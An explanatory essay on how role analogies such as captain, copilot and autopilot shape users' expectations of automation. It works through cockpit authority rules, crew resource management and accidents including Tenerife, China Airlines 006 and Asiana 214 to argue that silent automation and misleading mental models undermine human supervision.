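# Role analogies for automation, such as captain and copilot, and what they lead users to expect

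## What is a role analogy, and what do captain, copilot and autopilot mean in a cockpit?

A role analogy describes a machine as the holder of a human job or position. Software companies sell copilots and assistants, Tesla has sold a driving system under the name Autopilot, and some firms present AI programs to their staff as employees. Most people know roughly what an assistant does, so one word can replace several pages of instructions, but much of what they know about assistants is not true of the program.

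A user hears the word first, then tries the machine, and forms a mental model, a set of working beliefs about what the system does, when it stops doing it, and what it needs from the user. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) point to two Microsoft chatbots, Tay and Xiaoice, that shared the same underlying technology. Microsoft described Tay as an AI with "no chill" and Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear". Trolls targeted Tay and Microsoft withdrew it, while Xiaoice gained millions of monthly users. The bots also served different countries, so the comparison proves little by itself, and Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions cannot fully explain the different outcomes.

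Their everyday example is the administrative assistant. We expect such a person to know our calendar but not to supply a recipe for stoat sandwiches, and we bring both assumptions to a program with the same title. In practice we assume much more. Suppose an office installs a scheduling program and introduces it as everyone's new assistant. On Monday a manager types in that Thursday's lunch with her daughter must not move. On Wednesday a client asks for Thursday at noon. A human assistant would remember Monday's instruction and would probably phone her before moving the lunch. If he had already moved it by mistake, he would admit it and try to put it back. The program may do none of this, even if it is excellent at finding free slots. The manager expects it to because it is called an assistant, although she never heard this from the vendor or read it in the manual.

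An expectation mismatch is the gap between what a user believes a system will do and what it does. With office software, people often discover the mismatch with little harm. Khadpe and colleagues cite interviews in which users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa repeatedly ran into the products' limits, then fell back on using them for menial jobs. A mismatch is more serious when the machine is moving and the user is its safeguard. Supervision means watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs or reaches its limits, and users who believe the system will warn them have a reason to watch it less. Experiments have to test whether people actually watch less because of a system's name.

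Outside aviation, the question comes up mostly with cars and AI software. The engineering body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system on that scale steers and controls speed together, but the driver must watch the road at all times. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them.

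### Control, authority and responsibility

In most jobs, the same person has control, authority and responsibility, so a single title tends to cover all three. Control is the power to direct the aircraft at this moment, by hand or through settings. Authority is the right to decide, including the right to reverse someone else's decision. Responsibility is the obligation to answer for the outcome afterwards, to an employer, a regulator or a court.

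US airline rules distinguish performing a task from being responsible for it. For supplemental operations, a category that includes charter flights, an airline's director of operations may delegate the functions of starting, diverting or ending a flight but not the responsibility for them. This rule appears in *Flight Operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Responsibility also stays with a person who hands a task to a machine, and the machine could not take it on even if the rules allowed it.

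Four questions distinguish most roles: who acts, who watches, who can overrule whom, and who answers for the result. Acting, overruling and answering correspond to control, authority and responsibility. Watching needs its own question because it is the easiest part of a job to leave unassigned. An unfinished task is easy to see, but a colleague who has stopped paying attention looks much like one who hasn't. Pilots often fail to notice the lapse in themselves, according to *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues to airlines.

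### The captain

Aviation took its cockpit titles from ships, along with some of the powers attached to them. *Who's the Boss*, a primer from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), compares the authority of a pilot in charge to that of sea captains in the days of sail. Captain is a rank, and on an airline flight the captain normally fills the legal role of pilot in command.

Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines that role in section 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR). The pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation of" the aircraft. This gives the pilot in command responsibility and authority but doesn't require them to handle the controls. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from any rule in the same part of the regulations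 as far as the emergency requires, and must then send the regulator a written report if asked.

The airline rules go further. Rule 121.533 gives the pilot in command "full control and authority" over the other crew members and their duties during the flight, "without limitation", even if the pilot lacks the certificates to do their jobs. The captain's authority therefore doesn't depend on being the best person aboard at a given task. But on scheduled flights the captain shares responsibility for preflight planning, delay and release with an aircraft dispatcher on the ground, who must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot go on safely.

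### The first officer

Copilot is the everyday word for the first officer, a second qualified pilot who regularly flies the aircraft, though people outside aviation often picture a helper. According to the reference article *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, the captain decides before each leg which of the two will fly it, or fly a particular part such as the descent and landing.

Whoever takes the leg becomes the pilot flying, which the 2017 FAA guidance defines as the pilot who controls the aircraft's path at a given time, in the air or on the ground. The other becomes the pilot monitoring, who follows the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any actual or suspected departure from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. These roles don't depend on rank. When the first officer flies the leg from the right-hand seat, the captain, in the left, mostly monitors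 but keeps final authority. Pilots exchange the roles aloud, one assigning and the other accepting, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft, so that both know who is flying. eCFR rule 121.544 legally requires any pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), an earlier edition of the same guidance, rejected that title because it "misses the point": crew studies, accident data and pilots' own experience all showed how much depended on that pilot's monitoring. The FAA thus thought a job title could mislead professionals about their own job. Changing the title did not solve the problem. A later FAA advisory committee paper names Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447, both in 2009, and Asiana 214, in 2013, as leading examples of crews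 that monitored badly. It attributes part of the failure to airlines' poor procedures and training, which a new title cannot fix. In 2017 the FAA was still finding airline manuals that did not clearly define the two roles.

The monitoring pilot can take over the controls. In an example from the 2017 guidance, the monitoring pilot sees that the aircraft is slightly above the correct path to the runway and calls "1-dot high", a reading from the cockpit display. The flying pilot should answer "correcting" and correct the path. If two successive calls get no response and safety requires it, the monitoring pilot says "I have control, going around", becomes the pilot flying, and breaks off the landing. The two-call rule is partly meant to catch what the FAA calls subtle incapacitation, since a pilot who has fallen ill can look like one who is concentrating.

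All this also applies when the silent pilot is the captain. It seems compatible with the captain's authority "without limitation" mostly because a takeover transfers control of the aircraft but leaves the captain in command. The FAA's guidance is also advisory, so each airline has to write the conditions for a takeover into its own procedures. A captain who knows those conditions has less reason to treat a takeover as mutiny.

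The technology industry's copilot is more obedient than a real first officer. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023), both at Microsoft, describe a co-pilot as subservient to a pilot who makes the critical decisions, hands out tasks and takes them back. They also expect the co-pilot to back up the pilot and take over tasks when needed. Their account fits the captain's final legal authority, but it fits how crews work less well, because a real first officer flies whole legs while the captain monitors, and may have to take the controls from a captain who does not respond.

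A second pilot does much besides fly the plane. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports technology researcher Sami Makaleinen's argument that two pilots constantly check their perceptions with each other, asking whether the other heard an odd sound or caught what the controller said, and that each can spot early signs of illness in the other. Part of the industry wanted to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rested. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency decided that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. One reason was that present automation cannot cope when the pilot at the controls is incapacitated or fatigued.

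### Tenerife and the duty to object

Junior pilots did not always have such clear instructions to challenge a captain. The standard example is the collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* reconstructs it from the cockpit recordings. A bomb at Gran Canaria's airport had diverted two Boeing 747s, one KLM and one Pan Am, to Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so both crews had to taxi along the runway, and low cloud hid both planes from the control tower.

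The KLM aircraft reached the far end of the runway and turned around for takeoff. The first officer, who was junior to the captain, made one successful objection. He told the captain to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain replied that he knew, and told him to ask for it.

The controller then gave them a clearance for the route after takeoff, but not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading it back, the captain opened the throttles, and this time the first officer raised no objection. He added to his readback that they were "now at takeoff", which the controller took to mean the aircraft was waiting in position. The controller told them to stand by. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway, and the overlapping transmissions produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit that made both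 messages hard to hear.

In the next exchange, which was audible, the controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they agreed. The KLM flight engineer, the third member of the crew, correctly inferred that the Pan Am aircraft might still be on the runway and asked whether it was not clear. The captain did not catch the question. The engineer asked again, and the captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". Neither of the other two crew members said anything more, and about thirteen seconds later the aircraft collided. The crash killed 583 people, including everyone aboard the KLM flight, and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

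Both men had the information, and one of them nearly used it, but he put it as a question, which left the decision with the captain. The official findings are more cautious about this than the story's later reputation. In *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation attributed the fundamental cause to four things the captain did: he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and told the engineer that the runway was clear. The list does not include the other two men's silence, which the investigators discussed elsewhere, suggesting only that the men were "perhaps influenced by his great prestige". The investigators also gave considerable weight to other pressures, including worsening visibility and a new Dutch law on duty hours under which a captain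 who overran the limit risked prosecution. Their three recommendations concerned exact compliance with clearances and the wording of radio messages, and did not address how a crew should handle a captain who is wrong.

In *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm trace that remedy in the United States to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers attributed most of the human error in air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. That same year, US accident investigators partly blamed a 1978 United Airlines crash on a captain who did not accept input from his juniors and a flight engineer who was not assertive enough. United started the first comprehensive American course in 1981. It adapted a management seminar in which participants diagnosed their own managerial style, and it aimed to make captains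 less authoritarian and juniors more assertive. Some pilots denounced such courses as "charm school".

The training was first called cockpit resource management, and later crew resource management, or CRM. The FAA defines it broadly as the effective use of all available resources, human and otherwise, to achieve safe and efficient flight. It changed the first officer's role in an important way by making speaking up part of the job, so that an objection no longer had to look like a breach of rank.

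Helmreich and colleagues explain that accident rates cannot show whether the training worked, because accidents are too rare and courses too varied for any strong conclusion within a reasonable period. They put more trust in observations from ordinary flights, which showed the desired changes in behaviour where airlines combined the training with simulator practice and regular refreshers. However, pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas declined over the years even with refreshers, and every airline had a few pilots whom no course could influence.

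The training also transferred poorly to other countries. Helmreich and colleagues argue that urging first officers to be assertive may have little effect in countries where subordinates do not question superiors. If so, "copilot" creates different expectations in different places, and a designer who uses the word for a product cannot be sure which expectations the user has.

In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) find that the evidence is little better now. Two large reviews, not limited to aviation, found that trainees value CRM and report improved attitudes and behaviour, but neither could establish an effect on an organisation's safety. Pollitt and colleagues also cite a study in which many first officers still hesitated to speak up when the atmosphere in the cockpit made it feel unsafe. First officers have a duty to object, but the idea of the first officer as a colleague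 who always speaks up reflects the rules more than everyday practice.

### The autopilot

An autopilot is equipment that holds or follows flight targets set by the crew. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, describes the two-axis type found in most small aircraft. It controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank of the wings), so it can hold a heading and an altitude or fly a programmed course using directions from the navigation system. Airliner systems do much more, often with a companion system that manages engine thrust, but they also follow targets chosen by the crew.

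How it does so depends on the mode, a setting that determines what an automated system controls and how it responds to the same input. In vertical speed mode, for example, the autopilot is set to hold a chosen rate of climb. At high altitude, where the engines have little thrust to spare, the aircraft may have to lose speed to maintain that rate. The FAA singles out this use of the mode as a risk that pilots must understand. A human pilot at the controls would ideally feel uneasy as the speed fell, but the autopilot continues to hold the climb rate.

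Designers can build protections into an autopilot, and regulators require some of them. The Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*) requires large aircraft to have a means of preventing the flight guidance system from steering towards an unsafe speed. The system must also display its current mode, any mode waiting to engage and any change from one to another. The position of the selector switch does not count as a display, since it shows what the pilot asked for and the system may since have changed to something else. The safety recommendation *SE032* called for new aircraft designs to alert the crew if the aircraft's response differed significantly from what the autopilot had been commanded to do. A first officer does not need a specific instruction to speak up about such a problem, but an autopilot detects and announces only what somebody planned for in advance. The design researcher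 Donald Norman based a well-known comparison of autopilots and first officers on this difference.

The pilots therefore have to monitor the autopilot. In its policy on certifying autopilots, the FAA expects the crew to notice when the equipment is not performing a function safely and to correct it in time, even though no pilot is performing that function by hand. At least one pilot should be monitoring the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. To do that, the crew needs an accurate mental model of the autopilot's modes, and the 2017 guidance lists inadequate models among the barriers to good monitoring. It directs pilots to the flight mode annunciator, which displays the active modes, to learn "who is doing what". The phrase treats the autopilot as another crew member, which shows that the analogy comes naturally even to regulators.

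The FAA has become stricter about the word "control". In 2017 it still described an aircraft as "under AP control", AP being the autopilot, though it added that the pilot flying stays engaged throughout. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) holds that the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane", whether the automatic systems are on or off, and classes those systems as tools. This is plainly not literally true, because the autopilot moves the control surfaces when it is on. But the FAA warns that airline policies concerned only with the use of automation can misplace responsibility for the flight path onto the system, when it should remain with the pilots at all times. By saying that the pilot is always in control, the agency rejects the idea that the autopilot is responsible whenever it is flying. This does not settle how courts divide the blame after an accident.

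For an airliner under US rules and FAA guidance, the four role questions come out as follows.

| | Captain | First officer | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Flies the legs he or she keeps, by hand or through the autopilot | Flies the legs the captain assigns, by hand or through the autopilot | Moves the controls to meet targets set by the crew |
| Who watches? | Monitors the autopilot, and the first officer when the first officer flies | Monitors the autopilot, and the captain when the captain flies | Checks only the conditions its designers built in |
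| Who can overrule whom? | Has final authority over the crew and can disconnect the autopilot | Must challenge errors, can take over from an unresponsive captain under airline procedures, and can disconnect the autopilot | Has no authority over either pilot |
| Who answers for the result? | Directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft | Answers for his or her own flying and monitoring | Cannot answer; people and organisations do |

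## Why is handing control to an autopilot unlike handing it to a copilot?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) describes two thought experiments. In one, the captain of an aircraft hands control to the autopilot. In the other, the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation, because someone or something else now keeps the aircraft on course.

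Suppose an engine on the right wing slowly loses power. The aircraft pulls to the right, and the pilot or autopilot has to turn the control wheel further and further left to hold it straight. An autopilot does this without comment, but a copilot would probably soon remark that he keeps having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. Even if he doesn't know the cause, his remark is enough to make the captain look around the cockpit while there is still plenty of control left.

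The argument behind the thought experiments has four premises:

1. Supervisors can step in effectively only if their mental model of the system is up to date.
2. They keep it up to date through feedback, from the equipment or from other people.
3. A human partner supplies much of this feedback in passing, because crews talk as they work.
4. An autopilot compensates for a disturbance silently.

With an autopilot, therefore, the supervisor may learn of trouble only when the compensation runs out, which is also when the least time remains.

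The fourth premise follows from how an autopilot works. It compares the aircraft's actual state with the target, moves the controls to reduce the difference, and repeats. The better it does this, the less the crew can see of a problem, because it removes the symptom that would have alerted them. Norman adds that the equipment can work without reporting any of this to a human. A designer whose task is to build something that holds a heading can therefore complete it without adding such reports.

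Norman's *Problem of Automation* (1990) concludes that people wrongly blame "overautomation" for problems that come from poor feedback. Autopilots of the time were powerful enough to take over the flying but could not handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed. Norman wanted them made either less intelligent, so that a person stayed in control, or more intelligent, so that they could report as a colleague does. Some fifteen years later he still thought the paper relevant, especially as automation moved into cars.

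The thought experiments describe only what we would expect a first officer to do. Norman's evidence came from three real flights, two with an autopilot flying and one without.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

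The aircraft had slowed in light turbulence, and at about 10:11 the automatic throttles moved forward to regain speed. Three engines responded normally, but the outer engine on the right wing did not, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. Pilots usually correct uneven thrust with the rudder, on the tail, but this autopilot could not move it. It could only use surfaces on the wings to roll the aircraft against the pull, which turned the control wheel in front of the pilots to the left.

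| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Until the wheel reached its limit, the instruments that pilots normally scan showed little except a falling airspeed. The heading changed by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes. The wheel showed the problem clearly, but the captain did not regularly scan it, and his hands were not on it. After the wheel reached its limit, the autopilot stayed on for 67 seconds with no more roll control to apply.

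The captain was watching the airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and took control of an aircraft that was already far over on its side. It entered cloud and he lost his bearings. The 747 rolled all the way round and fell more than 30,000 feet before he stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

In his livelier retelling, *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* (1992), Norman writes that the autopilot "gave up" on a crew who were only starting to look into the engine. The NTSB report doesn't quite support this. The autopilot remained engaged until the captain switched it off, and the crew had been discussing the engine for some time. The flight engineer had told the captain that it had failed. The first officer had warned the captain about the falling speed and, at around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, told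 him that the aircraft was banking right. The crew were talking to each other, but nobody mentioned the control wheel because none of them was holding it.

The investigators agreed with Norman on that narrower point. They wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that a captain flying by hand would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance. This also shows that the first officer in the thought experiment has two separate advantages over the autopilot, since he feels that the effort is unusual and he mentions it. A captain flying by hand would feel it without being told.

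The two accounts differ most on blame. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training called for him to correct with rudder and disconnect the autopilot early, and he had more than three minutes to do so. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews had continued without incident. Norman blamed the automation for giving so little feedback. He imagined an autopilot that first mentioned the pull to the right casually, then warned more formally that it was close to its limit. The earlier flights show that a crew could avoid an accident without such warnings, but a warning one minute before the captain disconnected the autopilot would have reached him while the wings were still almost level.

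### The fuel leak

Norman takes his other autopilot case from a February 1987 report in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of incidents that might have become accidents. The aircraft had three engines and a crew of three, and the first officer was flying with the autopilot on.

Soon after the crew levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer (the flight engineer) noticed that the fuel level in tank 3, in the right wing, was dropping, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2, in the body of the aircraft. He told the captain, who sent him into the cabin to look at the wing through a window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer returned and said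 that fuel was streaming from the wing. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

*Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* gives more of the captain's report. The aircraft flew so badly that he felt they might lose it. The crew dumped fuel from the opposite wing to restore balance and made an emergency landing at the nearest airport.

This is the best support for Norman's third premise. The autopilot had been correcting for the missing weight. The second officer did not know what the gauge reading meant, but his remark was still useful because it made the captain look around and notice the wheel.

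The wheel had been turning in full view of the crew, but pilots can miss that movement. Norman watched an informal repeat of the incident in NASA's Boeing 727 simulator. In his 1992 account, the autopilot kept turning the wheel further to the right and neither pilot noticed, even though one of the crew had clipped a chart to it and had to turn his head to read the chart. Norman's accounts differ on the second officer. In 1989 he wrote that the second officer missed the wheel despite having read the incident report. In 1992 he wrote that the second officer was the NASA scientist running the exercise and deliberately kept quiet about the leak. One informal run can't show how often crews would miss such a cue. Norman wrote in 1989 that he and his colleagues planned a careful replication and a formal experiment on the two thought experiments.

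The real incident complicates the comparison because the first officer was the pilot flying and didn't remark on the wheel. Norman's talkative first officer flies by hand, but first officers also fly through the autopilot, as this one did, and then they no longer feel the growing effort that would prompt them to speak. A captain who hands control to a first officer is often handing it to both a first officer and an autopilot.

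### A captain who did not answer

The third case involved no autopilot. On the night of 17 June 1979, an Air New England commuter aircraft was approaching Hyannis, on Cape Cod, in fog. The captain, the senior pilot, was flying, and the first officer was monitoring him. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an online database, the first officer made seven callouts during the approach. They included "minimums", the height at which the crew must see the runway or abandon the approach, and then "100 feet below". The captain acknowledged none of them. The aircraft hit trees about a mile and a half short of the runway, and the captain died.

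The captain may have been incapacitated the whole time. Norman suggested in 1989 that the captain was "possibly" already dead from a heart attack, and by 1992 Norman had changed this to "probably". The official investigators believed only that the captain's "degraded physiological condition" had seriously impaired him, and they could not determine conclusively why the crew failed to react. Fatigue is an obvious possible cause. The Aviation Safety Network, another accident database, records that the crew had reported for duty at 8:45 that morning and flown twelve legs before learning that they had to fly four more, which visibly upset the captain.

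The first officer could hardly have told from the silence alone that anything was wrong, because this captain rarely acknowledged callouts even when he was well. The captain also often flew low. He was a senior executive of the airline (its president according to Norman, its vice president according to the aircraft history site Twin Otter World) and had just hired the first officer. When the first officer called "100 feet below", the first officer looked outside because he believed the captain could see the approach lights. He had taken the silence to mean that the captain knew what he was doing.

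Other crews did badly in less unusual circumstances. Norman quotes the investigators' summary of an earlier United Airlines simulator study, in which captains quietly pretended to be incapacitated while flying an approach. The aircraft hit the simulated ground in 25 per cent of cases. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were very reluctant to take control. Norman doesn't give the number of crews, so the percentage may come from only a few flights. The study also predates most of the training that now teaches first officers to speak up.

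Current technology may not reliably detect an incapacitated pilot either. The US pilots' union ALPA (2025) maintained that it cannot. The union has an interest in this claim because it campaigns against smaller crews, but European regulators reached a similar conclusion about present cockpits that year.

Norman's Cape Cod example shows, as he intended, that silence is dangerous with or without automation, but it also weakens his third premise. A human partner supplies feedback in passing only if he is well, has noticed something and feels free to mention it. The crew at Tenerife was healthy and still fell silent. Norman wrote that with a first officer flying by hand, the crew would "almost definitely" have detected the engine failure or the fuel leak much earlier, though "probably" would have been a safer claim.

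Under the FAA's two-call rule, pilots have an agreed way to interpret silence, but the rule works only where pilots normally answer. The captain of the Cape Cod flight answered so rarely that a first officer who applied the rule strictly would have had grounds to take over on almost any approach.

### Why not just add an alarm?

A simple alarm might well have been enough on China Airlines 006. On the recorder's figures, an alarm set at 20 degrees of wheel would have gone off 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 105 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An alarm set at 7 degrees would have given him about half a minute more, but presumably it would also have sounded on many flights where nothing was wrong.

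What an alert measures is just as important. The mismatch alert called for in safety recommendation SE032 would have come very late on this flight, because the aircraft barely deviated from its commands until the wheel reached its limit. It would have been more useful to measure how much control input the autopilot was applying.

Norman conceded that any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive wheel movement or for a fuel leak, but he objected that the next fault will be a different one. If designers give every instrument its own threshold and buzzer, the cockpit fills with unreliable alarms and pilots struggle to tell which ones deserve attention. He wanted feedback closer to the way colleagues mention things to each other, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. Existing attempts either gave the crew too little information or acted like a "back-seat driver".

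Part of that problem has become easier. To catch the fuel leak without a rule written for that one fault, a program would have to understand that tank 3 should not be emptying while the engines draw from tank 2. In 1989 this was a research problem. Current AI programs can probably work it out if they have the gauge readings. It takes a separate skill to decide when the discrepancy is worth interrupting two busy people, and how to raise it with them.

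### What a team player has to do

Later researchers tried to spell out what Norman's talkative colleague was doing. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic requirements. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, expanded this into a longer list. They started from what people need in order to work together: an agreement to cooperate, which they call the Basic Compact, along with predictability, openness to direction, and common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that the partners share. To be a team player, in their account, a machine must:

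1. keep to the Basic Compact, which includes repairing misunderstandings and signalling when it can't continue;
2. model what its partners intend and whether they are having difficulty;
3. be reasonably predictable, and able to predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret its partners' signals;
7. negotiate about goals when the situation changes;
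8. treat plans as tentative and work them out jointly;
9. help direct attention to what is important at the moment;
10. keep the effort of coordination down for everyone.

The crew can direct an ordinary autopilot fairly well, since they can change its targets or switch it off. But it is bad at drawing their attention to problems, which Klein and colleagues discuss in terms of silent compensation. They want the machine to signal when it is having trouble and when it is nearing the limit of its authority. They share Norman's doubts about alarms, because an alarm with a rigid threshold tends to sound too early or too late.

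"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) says that no machine is likely to enter fully into a Basic Compact, though future ones might manage it about as well as a young child or a novice. Machines that converse fluently have since become common, and their fluency clearly helps with some of the ten challenges. A user can give such a machine directions in ordinary words, ask about its intentions and argue with it about goals. Most of the other challenges depend on what the machine can do besides converse.

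If the China Airlines 747's autopilot could talk and the captain had asked it at 10:13:05 how the aircraft was doing, it would have truthfully replied that heading and altitude were on target, reassuring him at the wrong moment. A strip of lights next to the airspeed indicator, where he was already looking, could instead have shown how much of its available wheel travel the autopilot had used. At 10:13:05 the strip would have been almost nine-tenths full. Although the lights can't hold a conversation, they come closer to meeting requirements 5 and 9 than the voice does.

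The Basic Compact is even easier to imitate. A system can produce the sentence "I'll tell you if anything changes" whether or not any part of it will still be checking an hour later. When a first officer says this, the captain can rely on the officer's training and professional duty, and on their both being on the same aeroplane. With a machine, the captain needs to know what it monitors, how often, and what counts as a change, and can't learn any of this from the way it speaks.

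An autopilot that speaks fluently could even leave its supervisor worse off. Pilots don't expect an ordinary autopilot to mention a strange pull to the right, so a careful pilot knows to check the wheel. If a system comments sensibly on weather, fuel and traffic, its user has reason to expect it to mention the pull too, and to take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The first officer at Cape Cod made a similar inference about his captain. This argument rests on the list and a few accidents, not on an experiment. The experiment Norman planned in 1989 could test it with one added condition. Researchers would give crews a slowly growing fault with a silent autopilot, a talking one or a first officer flying by hand, and record how much control was left when the captain first learned of the trouble.

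## Why did trained pilots misjudge the automation they supervised?

Norman blamed poor feedback, and China Airlines 006 partly supports him. But other crews have crashed with the crucial information on a display in front of them, so it would not be enough for an autopilot to report problems as a colleague does. A crew may have the wrong mental model of the equipment and not realise what the display implies. They may understand the equipment well but be thinking about something else. Or they may see the problem but lack the skill to fix it, because the automation has been doing that job for years.

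Accident summaries often group wrong mental models, poor monitoring and lost skill together as over-reliance on automation. The differences matter for role analogies because a job title can give someone a wrong model of the automation, and so a reason to monitor it less, but it could make a pilot worse at landing only if it led an airline to believe that landings no longer need practice.

### A wrong model: Asiana 214

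On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was his instructor, who was legally in command and had never supervised a trainee in service. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the sequence of events, and Rosenkrans's *Lasting Impact* (2015) reports what two of the investigators learned about the trainee's beliefs.

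Air traffic control had told the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and they reached that point well above the correct path. The trainee wanted to descend and slow down quickly. He selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set, and expected it to reduce thrust. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the system began a climb.

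He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This was an understandable reaction to a climb he did not want, but it also changed the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that does not control airspeed and leaves the levers where the pilot puts them, in this case at idle. None of the three pilots noticed the change. An investigator explained in HindSight (2014) that the word HOLD appears in green on a display in front of each pilot. A pilot who was unsure of the modes could easily think it referred to the speed rather than the position of the levers.

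At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, which was correct for the approach, but it was still falling. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the about 700 needed to stay on the correct path. According to the NTSB's board meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, the instructor called "speed" and added full thrust at 90 feet and 110 knots. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

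The trainee wrongly believed that the autothrottle would resume control of the speed after he had moved the levers by hand. He also wrongly believed that a feature called "wake-up" would always add thrust before the speed became dangerously low. According to the trade publisher Informa Markets, he had seen the feature demonstrated in simulator training and told investigators he was "astonished" that the aircraft would do this. Wake-up works when the autothrottle is completely disconnected, but not when it is connected and in HOLD, as his was.

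The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows where to steer. If the autopilot and both flight directors had been off at once, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. The instructor followed an informal Asiana practice of turning both flight directors off and then his own back on, but he did it in an order that always left one on. Boeing's manuals for the 777 did not mention that cycling the switches could return the autothrottle to speed mode.

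A human colleague who had once rescued a pilot from a falling airspeed would presumably do it again, no matter who had last moved the levers. The term "wake-up" fits this picture rather well, because it suggests someone dozing who wakes when needed. In *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems* (2015), Kathy Abbott, a human factors specialist at the FAA, advised caution about calling an automated system another crew member, because it can create false expectations of how the system behaves. Her advice is a line on a slide, not a research finding. There is no sign that the Asiana trainee thought of the autothrottle as a colleague, and the simulator demonstration is enough to explain his mistake.

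The NTSB identified the crew's errors as the probable cause. They mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and were late to abandon the landing. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training "inadequately described". Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, gave this factor more weight. According to AOPA's report of the meeting, he thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do, possibly because training had misled him, and he did not consider the crew incompetent.

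An Asiana ground instructor had warned his students, including the trainee, about the exception and called it an "anomaly". The airline did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it. The trainee had been impressed by the demonstration and had heard only one spoken warning, so it is not very surprising that he remembered the demonstration rather than the warning. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing include in that demonstration the circumstances in which the protection does not work. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to make such systems more intuitive, so it did not treat the problem as one of training alone.

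Boeing's chief of flight deck engineering, Bob Myers, gave a different answer at the NTSB's hearing. According to the Lincoln Daily News, he pointed out that pilots who are concerned about what the automation is doing can quickly switch to flying by hand. However, this option only helps pilots who are already concerned.

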